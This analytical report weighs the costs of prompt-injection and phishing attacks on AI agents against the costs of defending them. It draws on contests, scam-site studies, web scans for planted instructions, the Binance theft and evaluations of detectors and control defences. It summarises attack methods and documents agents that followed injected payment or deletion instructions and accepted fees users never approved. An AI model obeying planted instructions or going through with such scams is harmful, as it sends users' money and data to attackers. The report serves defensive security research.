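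Attacks developed on Opus, the strongest model, were the most reusable. When Dziemian and colleagues reran a selection of successful attacks, those that had broken Opus worked on each of the other models 44% to 81% of the time. Separate searches on just four of the other models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Kimi K2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) would take about 210 attempts. An attacker who wants to reach users of many models may do better to start with the hardest one to break, as long as it can be broken in that scenario.

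Contestants and criminals have different incentives. The contest's $40,000 in prizes came to about 15 cents per attempt, which would be very poor pay for anyone not also attracted by the challenge. *LLMail-Inject* awarded more points for harder levels and for solving them early, so skilled people spent time on levels where a thief would have given up. A thief would look for the easiest target with money in it and use the same attack on every copy of it, which contests do not reward.

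Contestants had advantages too. Neither contest penalized failure, and Dziemian and colleagues showed contestants the agent's conversation and told them which action to aim for. Real attackers would have to find this out for themselves, so Dziemian and colleagues regard the contestants' success rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

These figures also go out of date within months. The selected attacks worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro 45% of the time, but only 16% of the time on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, which had not been in the contest. Nobody had tried to adapt the attacks to the newer model, and doing so might close some of that gap.

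### When an agent reads the phishing email

*SusBench* (2025) gave 29 people and five agents the same test on dark patterns, which are website designs that push users towards choices they might not want. The people avoided 67.5% of them and the agents between 62.4% and 68.3%, so a website owner would have gained about as much from either kind of visitor. However, dark patterns are milder than fraud, and many people are used to them.

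For phishing emails, the nearest comparison comes from separate studies. Tan, Li and Zhao (2026), in *AgentPhishing*, gave agents a simulated inbox and counted how often they flagged or discarded a phishing email and how often they followed its instructions. Six agents caught every phishing email in a sample from old public collections. Tan and colleagues then used a program to adapt the emails to each agent based on that agent's responses. In 180 tests of the adapted emails, the agents failed to catch 51 (28%) and complied with 21 (12%).

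That 12% is close to the 10% of German university employees who clicked, but the average means little because the agents differed widely. Claude Sonnet 5 never complied with an adapted email. When the researchers tested a general-purpose version of the attack on nine more agents, four complied more than 45% of the time and caught fewer than one email in ten. If each email cost three cents, as in the German trial, a success against those four would cost less than seven cents, while a click from an employee cost 30 cents. An agent's compliance is also more useful to the attacker because it can include handing over the information, whereas an employee who clicks may still become suspicious on the next page.

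Each attack-agent pairing used only about a dozen phishing emails, so the individual rates are rough. Nobody adapted the emails to the German employees by trial and error, a process that is much harder with people than with agents.

Fake websites fool agents as well. *ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt 363 scam sites that victims or authorities had reported, and gave agents ordinary errands to do on them, such as buying a product or booking a rental. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna went through with the scam on 11% of the tasks, and agents running on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so on 35%. The other four models were in between.

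The agents were much more careful with secrets than with money. They went ahead in 28% of the scams that involved a payment, but in only 2% of those that asked for passwords, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet. In 45% of the cases where an agent fell for a scam, it had first mentioned something suspicious about that particular site. Some agents treated the user's request as permission to accept whatever the site demanded, including fees the user had never heard of.

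Wu and colleagues did not test people on the same sites, so nobody knows whether a human shopper would have done better. They also made sure that every site showed a sign of fraud before the final step, adding one themselves on about half of them. Real scams that show no sign until after the payment could fool agents more often. Every test began with the agent already on the fake site, so the study leaves out the scammer's cost of attracting visitors, such as buying advertisements, just as the German trial left out the spam filter.

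An agent may also escape a scam through incompetence. *When Bots Take the Bait* (2026) reports that manipulative content succeeded 12.4% less often on copies of real web pages than on simpler artificial ones. The agents had more trouble using the real pages but were no more suspicious of them, so the protection may vanish as agents get better at browsing.

Warnings are easier to give to agents than to people, because an agent's owner can attach one to every request and the agent will read it each time. When Wu and colleagues added a sentence to the user's request saying that some websites may be scams, three models fell for the scams 24 percentage points less often and completed 3 percentage points fewer of their tasks on legitimate sites. The German employees got their warning by email at least a week before the phishing started. Because everyone got it, the trial can't show how much it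 helped.

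## Observation: what attackers do to deployed systems

Experiments can show what an attack would cost, but not whether anyone carries it out. Long before AI agents existed, attackers used programs to fool other programs, mostly to get spam past email filters and to raise web pages in search rankings. The evidence on attacks against agents is newer, and there is much less of it.

### Spam against filters

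In *Spamalytics*, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) measured the campaign of nearly 350 million emails that Herley later used to compare mass and targeted attackers. They infiltrated Storm, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam, and replaced the links in some of its emails with links to harmless copies of the advertised sites. This let them count the people who visited and tried to buy. They did the same with two campaigns that offered free "postcard" software, the real version of which hijacked the recipient's computer.

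| Stage | Online pharmacy | Free postcard software |
|---|---|---|
| Emails sent | 347.6 million | 123.8 million |
| Accepted by a mail server (estimate) | 82.7 million | 31.2 million |
| Visits by people | 10,522 | 6,548 |
| Purchases or installations | 28 | 541 |

The pharmacy made one sale for every 12.4 million emails, while the postcard campaigns hijacked one computer for every 229,000. People were evidently much more willing to install free software than to buy from the pharmacy.

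The 28 sales would have brought in $2,731.88, or just under $8 per million emails. Hiring someone to send spam cost a little under $80 per million. An outside customer would therefore have paid almost $1,000 for each sale of about $98, and would probably have kept only half of the sale price. Kanich and colleagues therefore suspect that Storm's owners ran the pharmacy campaign themselves. The owners' main expense would have been the wages of two or three good programmers, a fixed cost. By a rough estimate, the whole network could have sold $3.5 million of pharmaceuticals a year.

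The best filters stopped nearly all the spam. Of every million pharmacy emails sent to test accounts, about 68 reached a Gmail inbox, 17 reached a Yahoo inbox and none reached a Hotmail inbox. At $80 per million emails sent, each one that reached a Gmail inbox cost $1.17. These figures come from one campaign over a few weeks, but they suggest that most visitors had weaker filters. If every provider had filtered as well as Gmail, only about 24,000 emails would have reached an inbox, and 44% of them would have had to bring in a visitor to account for the campaign's visits. Kanich and colleagues found many small email domains that seemed to have no effective protection.

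Defenders were also fast. Of the hijacked computers that sent back delivery reports, 81% appeared on a public blacklist. Most were listed before they received spamming instructions, and the others were listed a median of an hour and a half afterward. But a blacklist protects only the mail servers that consult it, so the spammers kept using blacklisted computers.

Spammers responded to blacklists by sending from other people's computers, and to text filters by using software that worded every message differently. Both sides automated their work, and spammers made up for lower success rates by sending more, until the total passed 120 billion messages a day. The result was a stalemate in which users of the big email providers saw little spam and spammers earned thin profit margins from everyone else.

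The stalemate was expensive for defenders. *Click Trajectories*, by Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, describes anti-spam protection as a multi-billion-dollar industry. But if every spammer in 2010 earned at about the same rate as the network that made $2.7 million from a third of the world's spam, they earned roughly $8 million in total.

### Spam against search engines

Millions of people rely on a search engine to choose websites, so an attacker who fools that one program doesn't have to contact any victims. Early search engines gave weight to the words on a page, so site owners repeated popular search terms in text too small or too pale for people to notice. When Google began to count links as votes, site owners built networks of sites that linked to each other and left links in other people's comment sections. Search companies learned to discount these tricks, and site owners looked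 for new ones.

Attackers can easily rehearse search manipulation, because anyone can change a page and watch where it appears in the results. The search engine's owner can simultaneously demote every page that uses a given trick. Neither side has won this contest either, and manipulating search results is now routine enough to be one step in larger frauds, including frauds against AI agents.

### Instructions planted on web pages

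*AI threats in the wild* (Google, April 2026) describes a search for prompt injections in Common Crawl, a public archive that copies 2 to 3 billion web pages a month. The archive leaves out most social media and anything behind a login.

Searching for phrases typical of prompt injection mostly turned up articles about the subject, so Google filtered pages in three stages. Software picked out pages with known phrases, its Gemini model classified the suspicious text as either related to the page's subject or out of place, and people checked the remaining pages.

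Many of the injections were pranks, such as instructions to change the AI assistant's tone, or requests to add useful context to a summary. Some businesses tried to make assistants recommend them, in one case using text apparently written by an automated marketing tool. Other site owners tried to keep AI systems away, and one sent them to a page that never finishes loading. A few injections were meant to steal data, and some told the assistant to delete the user's files, though Google thought the deletion instructions were unlikely to work. The malicious injections looked mostly like experiments or pranks by individuals. Google saw no significant use of the advanced methods researchers published in 2025.

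Google reported that malicious injections increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. At that rate they would triple in a year. Google published no counts, so the increase could have been from 25 to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300, and an increase from 25 to 33 could easily be chance.

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot, for 3,963 phrases. They found 27,860 candidates, of which 12,075 were real injections. These injections were on 9,676 pages, or one in 124,000. Searching two other databases, which index internet servers, brought the total to 15,387 injections. The table shows their apparent aims, and some injections had more than one.

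| Apparent aim | Injections | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it write nonsense | 8,894 | 58% |
| Protect personal data or copyright | 4,093 | 27% |
| Detect bots | 3,096 | 20% |
| Override instructions for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 17% |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 10% |
| Steal data | 13 | 0.1% |

There is no category for payments. In the Common Crawl data, site operators had planted 81% of the injections on their own sites. Khodayari and colleagues class the disruptive injections as offensive, but these usually targeted programs that copy websites in bulk, so many site owners may only have been trying to keep those programs out.

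The injections were also repetitive, with 54 templates accounting for 95% of them. Of the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection in that copy. Attackers don't yet seem to need to keep rewording their injections to get past filters, as spammers did.

Few of these injections work. Khodayari and colleagues took 100 of them and asked 13 models to summarise the pages they came from, in four formats. The models followed the injection in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The rate was 4.2% for small models and 0.6% for closed commercial ones. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) cites laboratory success rates above 60%, but for attacks that researchers designed to work on agents with tools.

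The success rate also depended on the page's format. Injections worked 3.9% of the time when the model received plain text, and 1.1% when it received a snapshot that kept the page's structure, which can help a model detect that the text was hidden. If an agent's developer kept that structure, an attacker would need about 3.5 times as many visits for each success, but this would do little to deter a site owner who pays nothing for each additional visit.

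### Requests for money and tools for sale

Most reports of attempts to steal money from agents come from companies that sell protection against such attacks. Unit 42, the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, has described injections it saw in its own monitoring data, but Khodayari and colleagues point out that it doesn't estimate how common they are.

Forcepoint, another security company, reported requests for payment in April 2026, in the same week as Google's scan. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, one page contained complete instructions for a PayPal payment and another directed agents to a donation link. Neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign. Forcepoint thought identical templates on several sites pointed to organised tooling, but this is weak evidence because people can copy a template without cooperating.

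In July, Zscaler, also a security vendor, described two campaigns that manipulated search rankings to lead agents to their sites. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reports that one site was disguised as software documentation and carried instructions for agents to buy a $3 licence key. The other imitated a cryptocurrency service so that agents would treat it as the genuine one. Zscaler tested its own agent on the first site with 26 different models, and the agent paid when running on four of them.

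If 4 in 26 visiting agents paid, the site would earn about 46 cents per visit. An attacker who spent $500 building and promoting it would need almost 1,100 visits from agents able to pay to break even. Zscaler's Amit Banker told SC Media that the attacker may have kept the price low to avoid fraud alerts and stay within agents' spending limits.

The OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, says the campaigns caused financial losses. Its source, Zscaler's research, doesn't support this. According to SC Media, the attacker's wallet had received some payments, but none for the amount the site requested. The only agents known to have paid were in Zscaler's tests.

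Criminals also advertise tools for prompt injection. *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the security company Proofpoint saw people developing and selling them on closed forums, with prices starting at about $150 a month. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) and ThreatCluster's *Cybercriminals Exploit Adversarial Prompt Injection Techniques Against AI Defenses* give the same price, but all three rely on Proofpoint, so they count as one observation. At $3 per payment, a customer would have to fool 50 agents a month to cover the subscription. As with stolen passwords, the $150 is an asking price, and it doesn't show that anyone has bought the tools or that they work.

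Skilled people may be scarce as well. Sophos' *AI in the underground*, another vendor report, finds that only a limited number of criminals use generative AI in their toolkits for deceiving people. However, it reports an increase since January 2026 in advertisements from criminals who want to hire or partner with AI specialists.

### The Binance theft

In October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, possibly the largest financial theft ever. The intrusion began in June, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*. The attackers got into two engineers' computers through a fake job interview and software hidden in an advertisement. On October 20, they used one of Binance's internal AI tools to help them reach two more engineers' computers. Slashdot's *Binance Says Hackers Used Fake Job Interviews,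 AI Tool* (2026) dates the theft to October 29.

*Expert warns of 'AI hacking bloodbath' following massive Binance cryptocurrency theft* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reported Eric Schiffer's warning that the theft marks the start of a wave of AI hacking. The article appeared on October 30, four days before Binance published its account of what had happened.

Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, instead told The Jerusalem Post that the novelty was that the victim had AI, not that the attacker did. "None of it required a model," Segal said of the other steps, which were a tampered software tool, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused passwords and an overly broad permission.

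News reports also differ on what caused the hack. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, emphasizes the interview, while Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened*, blames employees' "vibe coding" (letting AI write their software).

Segal's reading fits the published steps better, but even if the use of the AI tool was new, the attackers may not have needed it. Radar Digital's *Binance details US$ 6.34 billion attack and fake interview* (2026) reports that they used the tool to reach the systems that control the exchange's wallets, so it probably helped them get to the money. By then they had been inside for months and might have found another way. It is also unclear whether anyone deceived the tool. If the attackers gave it orders from a stolen account, this was a break-in, and stronger protection against prompt injection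 would not have helped.

The theft is weak evidence about whether automation makes attacks worthwhile, because the target was so valuable that attackers would have accepted the labour cost with or without AI. Fifty people working for five months at $100,000 a year each would have cost about $2 million, or 0.03% of the sum stolen.

Speed mattered much more. Radar Digital reports that withdrawals continued for nearly four hours, at an average of about $1.6 billion an hour. Stopping them an hour sooner could have saved more than most firms will ever spend on security. It also reports that $2.85 billion was blocked. If that was part of the stolen money, the thieves lost 45% of what they took.

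*Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (Cabral, 2026) reports that Binance has since rebuilt systems and withdrawn the affected engineers' credentials. Segal points out that a firm can also, at no cost, promise in advance not to punish employees who fall for a fake interview. These employees have a reason to keep quiet, because reporting the interview reveals that they were looking for another job, so the promise may bring the warning weeks earlier. Segal has no information on whether anyone at Binance kept quiet for this reason.

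### Why do real attacks look so crude?

In experiments, a successful prompt injection often costs between a few cents and a few dollars, and *AgentCanary* (2026) notes that a single injection planted on a web page can affect multiple agents. Yet most injections on real websites are stock phrases that today's models ignore. There are at least four possible explanations.

Agents may not have had much worth stealing. Most of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found targeted programs that only read pages, and attackers can't steal money through a program that can't make payments. Google adds that even when attackers took control of an AI system, it often couldn't carry out harmful actions reliably. The lack of anything worth stealing was probably a good explanation for the period of the two scans, which ended in February 2026.

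It is becoming less convincing. The OECD's *Trust Wallet Launches AI Agent Kit for Autonomous Crypto Transactions* (2026) describes software, released in March, that lets agents make real cryptocurrency payments. The OECD's *Binance Launches Agent OS Allowing AI Agents to Trade* (2026) reports that in August Binance began to let agents such as ChatGPT and Claude trade on customers' accounts with no built-in limit on losses. These launches don't show how many people use the products, but security companies also began to report requests for payment that spring, as one would expect if attackers target agents that can move money.

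Criminals may also earn more from people. According to ThreatCluster's summary of the Proofpoint research, attackers still concentrate on human targets. In the phishing experiments, fooling some agents cost less than getting an employee to click, but an attacker's profit also depends on the number of victims. If 10,000 agents with access to money visit a site and 10% of them pay $3, the attacker gets $3,000. A fraud that reaches a million people and takes $136 from one in a thousand of them would earn $136,000, so an attacker with time for only one of these would target people.

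That attacker could still add a few lines for agents to a page built to deceive people, since this costs almost nothing. The fake documentation site Zscaler described also targeted human developers. If agents are only a secondary target, the attacker has little reason to spend money on testing and improving the instructions, so one would expect crude injections.

Difficulty in cashing out can explain why theft is rare, but not why vandals and advertisers also use crude injections, since someone who wants to delete files or promote a product has nothing to cash out. For thieves, cashing out may still be the main obstacle, as it was with stolen bank passwords. It probably discourages attacks that go through PayPal or a card company, which can reverse payments and close accounts. But the $3 scam asked for cryptocurrency, which needs no bank and is hard to reverse.

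Finally, the scans may have missed the most effective attacks. Both looked for known phrases, and an attacker who finds injections by automated search has no reason to prefer those phrases. Khodayari and colleagues call their count a lower bound. Their method also misses text in most languages, instructions hidden in images, and sites that show the injection only to AI agents. Neither scan covered private email, where an injection could reach an agent with access to an inbox.

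Hidden attacks could far outnumber visible ones and still be rare. If the scan caught only 1% of the injections meant to steal data, the real number would be 1,300 instead of 13, or about one for every 900,000 addresses. A low count doesn't mean that few agents will encounter an injection, because an attacker can get a page to the top of the search results. But successful thefts should eventually produce complaints, although a loss of a few dollars might go unnoticed for longer than a large one.

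### Evidence that could settle the question

More than one explanation may be true, but they lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Few agents have anything worth stealing | Attacks improve as more agents get access to money and private data |
| People are more profitable | Instructions for agents appear mainly on sites that also target people, and stay crude until fraud against people pays less |
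| Cashing out is hard | Agents make fraudulent payments, but payment companies reverse many of them |
| Scans miss the good attacks | Agents misbehave on pages that the scans classed as clean |

Decoy agents would provide the most direct test. Researchers could give agents small, traceable wallets and fake passwords, send them on ordinary errands, and record every payment or disclosure they hadn't asked for. This would detect attacks by their effects, whatever their wording. If 100,000 visits produced no such incident, the researchers could be 95% confident that the rate on similar visits was below about 3 in 100,000. They would still miss attacks that work only on models other than the one they used, so they would need decoys running on several models.

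Finding injections by random browsing would be expensive. Known injections appear on one page in 124,000, so an agent that costs one cent per page would spend about $1,240 to find each one. The decoys should go where agents with money go, such as shops, cryptocurrency services and software documentation. Khodayari and colleagues found relatively high injection rates on shopping, job and web-hosting sites, including some of the more popular ones.

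Payment companies could test the cashing-out explanation without decoys if they recorded which payments agents made and how many of those the companies later reversed. To find out whether people are more profitable targets than agents, investigators would need to see inside a criminal operation, as Kanich and colleagues did with Storm. Records from a fraudulent site that targets both would be especially informative because they could show how much each group had paid.

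## Cost accounts: what defence costs and what it buys

Known injections on the web are rare and mostly crude, but an agent's owner can't tell in advance which message contains one. A defender who screens messages therefore has to pay to check all of them, even though nearly all are harmless, while an attacker pays only for attacks.

### The arithmetic of screening

Suppose a firm's agent reads a million messages a year, each check costs a tenth of a cent, and one message in 100,000 is an attack. The firm spends $1,000 to screen for 10 attacks, or $100 per attack. If each attack costs one cent to send, as in the earlier examples, the attacker spends 10 cents in total.

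False alarms can cost more than the checks. If the screen wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages, the firm gets about 10,000 false alarms, or 1,000 for every attack. Paying a reviewer $20 an hour to spend two minutes on each adds $6,667, which brings the total to $767 per attack. If 5% of the attacks would have succeeded, at a loss of $2,000 each, even a screen that caught every attack would save only $1,000 a year on average. The screening would pay for itself only if each successful attack cost the firm more than about $15,000.

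Deleting flagged messages automatically would save the reviewer's wages but could leave the agent unable to finish its work. Shire and Kim (2026) point out in *PIDS-Bench* that a user can sometimes rephrase a request the model refused, whereas a message blocked by a filter never reaches the model. One of their detectors scored above 0.98 out of 1 on a standard measure of accuracy, yet it blocked about a third of a set of harmless messages on security topics. They deliberately chose difficult messages, so most firms would see a lower rate.

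Long documents make false alarms more likely. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) considers a detector that splits a document into pieces and flags the whole document if any piece looks suspicious. A 2,000-word document has 402 pieces. If the detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless pieces, it will flag 98% of harmless documents of that length. To flag only 1% of those documents, it could wrongly flag only about one harmless piece in 40,000.

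Detectors also differ widely. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) tests fifteen of them on the text that tools return to an agent, such as calendar entries and payment confirmations. The table compares four detectors on AgentDojo's mock accounts and on BIPIA, a collection of emails, tables and code with planted instructions. The first two columns of figures use each detector's normal setting, and the last two use a setting that allows 1% false alarms.

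| Detector | Harmless AgentDojo outputs flagged | Harmless AgentDojo tasks stopped | AgentDojo injections caught | BIPIA injections caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 95.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (small version) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 60.9% | 31.7% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 37.7% |

A firm that selected a defence by its BIPIA score would choose PIGuard, which classified the message "Password updated" as an attack with high confidence. PIGuard's training data included 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs, which probably explains its high BIPIA score. Liu tested only fixed attacks, so an attacker who adapted would do better against all four defences.

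Liu's AgentDojo test had only 339 harmless outputs, so a detector that flagged none of them could still have a true false-alarm rate of nearly 0.9%, or about 9,000 false alarms per million harmless messages. Horizon-Labs did flag 0.7% of harmless outputs on a second set of agent tasks. A firm should therefore test a detector on many thousands of its own agent's messages before paying for it.

### Cheap checks first

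A firm can save most of this money by running an expensive check only on messages that a cheap one has flagged. Suppose the cheap check costs a thousandth of a cent per message and flags 1% of harmless messages, and the expensive one costs a full cent. For a million messages, the firm pays $10 for the cheap check and about $100 for the expensive one. If the expensive check also wrongly flags 1% of the harmless messages it receives, 100 false alarms remain, which cost $67 to review. The total falls from $7,667 to $177, or about $18 per attack.

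The saving comes with more missed attacks, because an attack now gets through if either check misses it. Two checks that each independently catch 90% of attacks will stop only 81% when both must agree. False alarms will also fall less than in the example if both checks tend to flag the same harmless messages.

Anthropic uses this design against jailbreaks. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which the first check cost about a third as much as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. If running the second check on all traffic would have cost a dollar, this version cost about 33 cents for the first check and 10 cents for the second. The first check made up 77% of the total, so making it cheaper was the obvious next step.

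The next version replaced it with a *probe*, a tiny classifier that reads the internal activity a model already produces while answering. The whole system then needed an eighth as much computation as before, and less than a fortieth as much as checking everything with one large classifier. It flagged 0.05% of real traffic, compared with 0.38% for Anthropic's original system. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the original added 23.7% to computation. If these comparisons of computation carry over between models, the newest version adds about 1%.

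Google DeepMind uses probes too. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) let a probe decide the clear cases and sent only the uncertain ones to a language model. One such combination made fewer errors than the language model alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. However, they found that their techniques did not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks. Cheaper screening saves the defender money, but it may not make an attack more expensive for someone who keeps trying. Both companies were looking for harmful requests from users, and neither study tested instructions hidden in the material an agent reads.

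Some attacks look harmless one message at a time, so a monitor may need to read the whole session. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) shows that if the monitor rereads the session so far at each step, its cost grows with the square of the session's length. In a session of 100 messages with 500 tokens each, reading every message once takes 50,000 tokens, while rereading at each step takes about 2.5 million. At $1 per million tokens, reading once costs $0.05 and rereading costs $2.53.

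### What defences cost in practice

Of the 41 defences against prompt injection in the February 2026 survey by Wang, Li and colleagues, 33 add computation, and 18 of those rely on an additional language model. Ten need a person to write rules or approve steps. Thirty-four also make the agent less useful because, unless a person steps in, they can't handle tasks in which the agent should act on what it reads, such as following the instructions in a setup file.

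A defence can appear to add little overhead because the agent does less. In the survey's own tests, an agent protected by Progent, which restricts the tools an agent may use, took 21% less time than an unprotected one because it refused early. It completed fewer than 30% of harmless tasks.

Other tests of Progent found much higher overhead. *CapLite* (2026) measured Progent at 63,400 tokens per task on small models, compared with 28,000 for an undefended agent. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), Progent needed about 15 times as many calls to a language model, because a model wrote the rules for each task and updated them after every tool call. A firm that wrote its rules once would avoid most of those calls.

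In the same evaluation, Progent's benefit depended on the type of task. On mock Slack tasks, it cut the attack success rate from 58% to 10.8%, but the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 47.5% to 20.8%. On office tasks, none of the attacks worked even without Progent, yet adding it cut completion from 56.3% to 28.5%.

The lost work adds up because Progent affects harmless tasks too. Suppose the Slack agent's completion rate falls by the same amount when nobody is attacking, each unfinished task costs the firm $1, and one task in 100,000 contains an attack. The firm then loses $26,700 of work for every attack. Since Progent stops about 47 more attacks in 100, a successful attack would have to cost the firm at least $57,000 to justify using Progent. A loss that large might be plausible for an agent with access to a company's bank account but not for one that summarises chat messages.

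Good protection doesn't have to increase token use. CapLite used 17,100 tokens per task, 39% fewer than the undefended agent, and no attack succeeded against it. CaMeL, an earlier defence that completed about as many tasks, used 93,700 tokens per task and let through 20 of 13,935 attacks. But a defence can have a low attack success rate and still leave the agent almost useless. DRIFT, another defence, stopped every attack on four of the models but completed less than 10% of the attacked tasks. All of these results are for small models.

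Defences can also slow an agent down. *AttriGuard* (2026) reports that simple filters added little or no delay, while defences that call another model were noticeably slower. AttriGuard itself roughly tripled the time per task, to between 32 and 41 seconds. That delay matters when a customer is waiting in a chat window, but not when an agent is sorting mail overnight.

### Reading everything with a large model

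The most extreme cost comparison comes from defending a computer network against break-ins. In *BlueSTAR*, Boboila, Cadet and colleagues (2026) calculated the cost of having a language model read all the security logs from a test network with ten office machines. The network produced 234,000 tokens of logs a second. Reading them with Claude Opus 4.7 would cost $37 million a year, and the model would still be 3.7 times too slow to keep up.

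Their alternative uses ordinary software to pick out signs of an attack and gives the model a short report every minute. This cuts the model's bill to about $2,000 a year. The firm would still have to pay to build and maintain the detection software.

The short reports also led to better decisions. During a simulated break-in, GPT-4o-mini proposed 469 actions when it was given the raw logs. Of these, 18 were correct and 313 would have cut off the defender's own machine. When it was given the reports instead, it took four actions, all correct. Giving a model more to read can therefore make a defence worse as well as more expensive.

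The full system also has fixed rules that respond to obvious attacks without waiting for the model. In one scenario, an intruder used a stolen password in a way that resembled routine maintenance. The system lost all five protected files when it used only the rules, and none when it used the model as well. A few thousand dollars a year for the model would be well spent if the files were valuable.

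### Does a bigger budget help attack more than defence?

In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) compared how much extra spending improves attack and defence. They asked models to solve 39 hacking puzzles and to search security logs for the answers to 31 questions about two simulated intrusions. They also calculated how each run would have scored if it had stopped at $0.80 per task. The table gives the gain, in percentage points, from spending more than that.

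| Model | Gain on hacking puzzles | Gain on investigations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18.8 | 2.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 10.3 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.6 | 6.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.0 | 4.0 |

The first two models fit the idea that money helps attackers more than defenders, but the other two don't. DeepSeek V4 Pro couldn't gain on the puzzles because its runs there had a limit of $0.75. Claude Opus 4.8 had little room to improve on the investigations, where it already scored 91.3% at $0.80, and GPT-5.5 had little room to improve on the puzzles.

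DeepSeek V4 Flash is the most informative case because it had plenty of room to improve as an investigator. Doubling its spending limit from $2.10 to $4.20 raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%, although it made about 500 more tool calls. Kassianik and colleagues think extra money often pays for more searches after the model has already missed the important record.

The investigation scores are also an unreliable measure of skill, since the questions have been public for years. GPT-5.5 earned 54.9% of the points without seeing any logs. The results are therefore weak evidence that attackers have a general advantage, but they suggest that a defender should check whether an investigating agent is finding the right records before giving it a larger budget.

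### Four ways to make an attack unprofitable

An attacker's expected profit is N(pv − c) − F, and a defence can change any of these terms. The table uses the earlier illustrative case of software attacking software, with its fixed cost of $20,000. It shows how much defenders would have to change one term, with the others held constant, for the attacker to only break even.

| Number to change | Original value | Break-even value | Change needed |
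|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success (p) | 5% | 0.02% | about 240-fold |
| Value of a success (v) | $2,000 | $8.20 | about 240-fold |
| Cost per target (c) | $0.01 | $99.60 | about 10,000-fold |
| Targets reached before the repair (N) | 50,000 | 200 | 250-fold |

No single defence is likely to achieve any of these changes, but several moderate ones together can. If defenders cut the chance of success, the value and the number of targets to a seventh each, the attacker loses about $5,500. Raising the cost per target is hardest because automation has brought it so close to zero.

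Robustness training and screening both lower an attack's chance of success. The cost of training per user falls as the product gains users, but screening costs money for each message, however many users there are.

Permission limits, confirmation and payment delays reduce what an attacker gains from a successful attack. A payment limit written in ordinary code costs almost nothing to run, while confirmation takes up the user's time. If approving a payment takes ten seconds, the user's time is worth $20 an hour, and one message in 100 leads to a payment, a million messages require 10,000 approvals and cost about $556. That is about $56 per attack, compared with $767 for the simple screen with human review. But confirmation depends on the user reading each request carefully, which people may stop doing after the first few hundred harmless ones.

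A delay before paying an unfamiliar recipient gives the owner time to notice fraud. If it lets the owner stop half of the stolen payments, it halves the attacker's income. A delay suits invoices better than share trading, where a day's wait can make a legitimate order worthless.

These limits don't stop an agent from making a bad decision that the rules allow. In the survey's tests, defences that control an agent's actions were good at stopping it from using a forbidden tool, but did little when an attacker changed the account number in a permitted payment or gave the agent false facts to act on. A firm could deal with changed account numbers by allowing payments only to approved suppliers, but false facts are harder to exclude by rule.

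Rate limits, identity checks and query prices raise the attacker's marginal cost and can also slow rehearsal. An attacker who needs 15,000 queries to train on a live product would need 150 days at 100 queries a day per account. With 150 accounts, the same job takes one day, so a rate limit works only if accounts are hard to get.

Identity checks can greatly limit what unverified users can do with one model and still have little effect on attackers if they can switch to another. In tests by Kassianik and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 9.4% of the hacking puzzles on an unverified account, mostly because it refused to try. After the researchers passed OpenAI's verification, it solved 87.2%, though other things may have changed between the two runs. But DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 86.4% with no refusals, at $1.45 per puzzle, so an unverified attacker could have used that model instead.

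None of these measures works well when one message reaches every target. Wang and Saxena put the cost of writing a false news item at less than a cent. They roughly estimate that an attacker could make $10 per trading agent by buying or selling ahead of the agents. A $1,000 fee per post would make the attack unprofitable against fewer than 100 agents, but it would also drive away most honest posters.

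Faster repair reduces the number of targets an attacker can reach, and software may be able to write some of the repairs. *CAITLYN* (2026) describes agents that develop new defences automatically. These defences reduced attack success to between 0% and 5.8% across three sets of tests, but on one set they wrongly blocked 12.9% to 19.4% of harmless inputs, many of which resembled attacks.

Such a filter could still be useful for a few hours while the developer prepares a better repair. If it wrongly blocked 15% of a million messages in a day, at a cost of 10 cents each, the firm would lose $15,000. The filter would be worth that loss if it prevented eight thefts of $2,000 each.

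### Making senders pay with computation

In 1992, Dwork and Naor proposed a way to discourage junk mail without charging senders money. The sender's computer would have to solve a puzzle for every email, and the recipient's computer could check the solution almost instantly. Someone sending a few emails would hardly notice the delay, while a spammer sending millions would need far more computers. Such schemes are now called *proof-of-work*.

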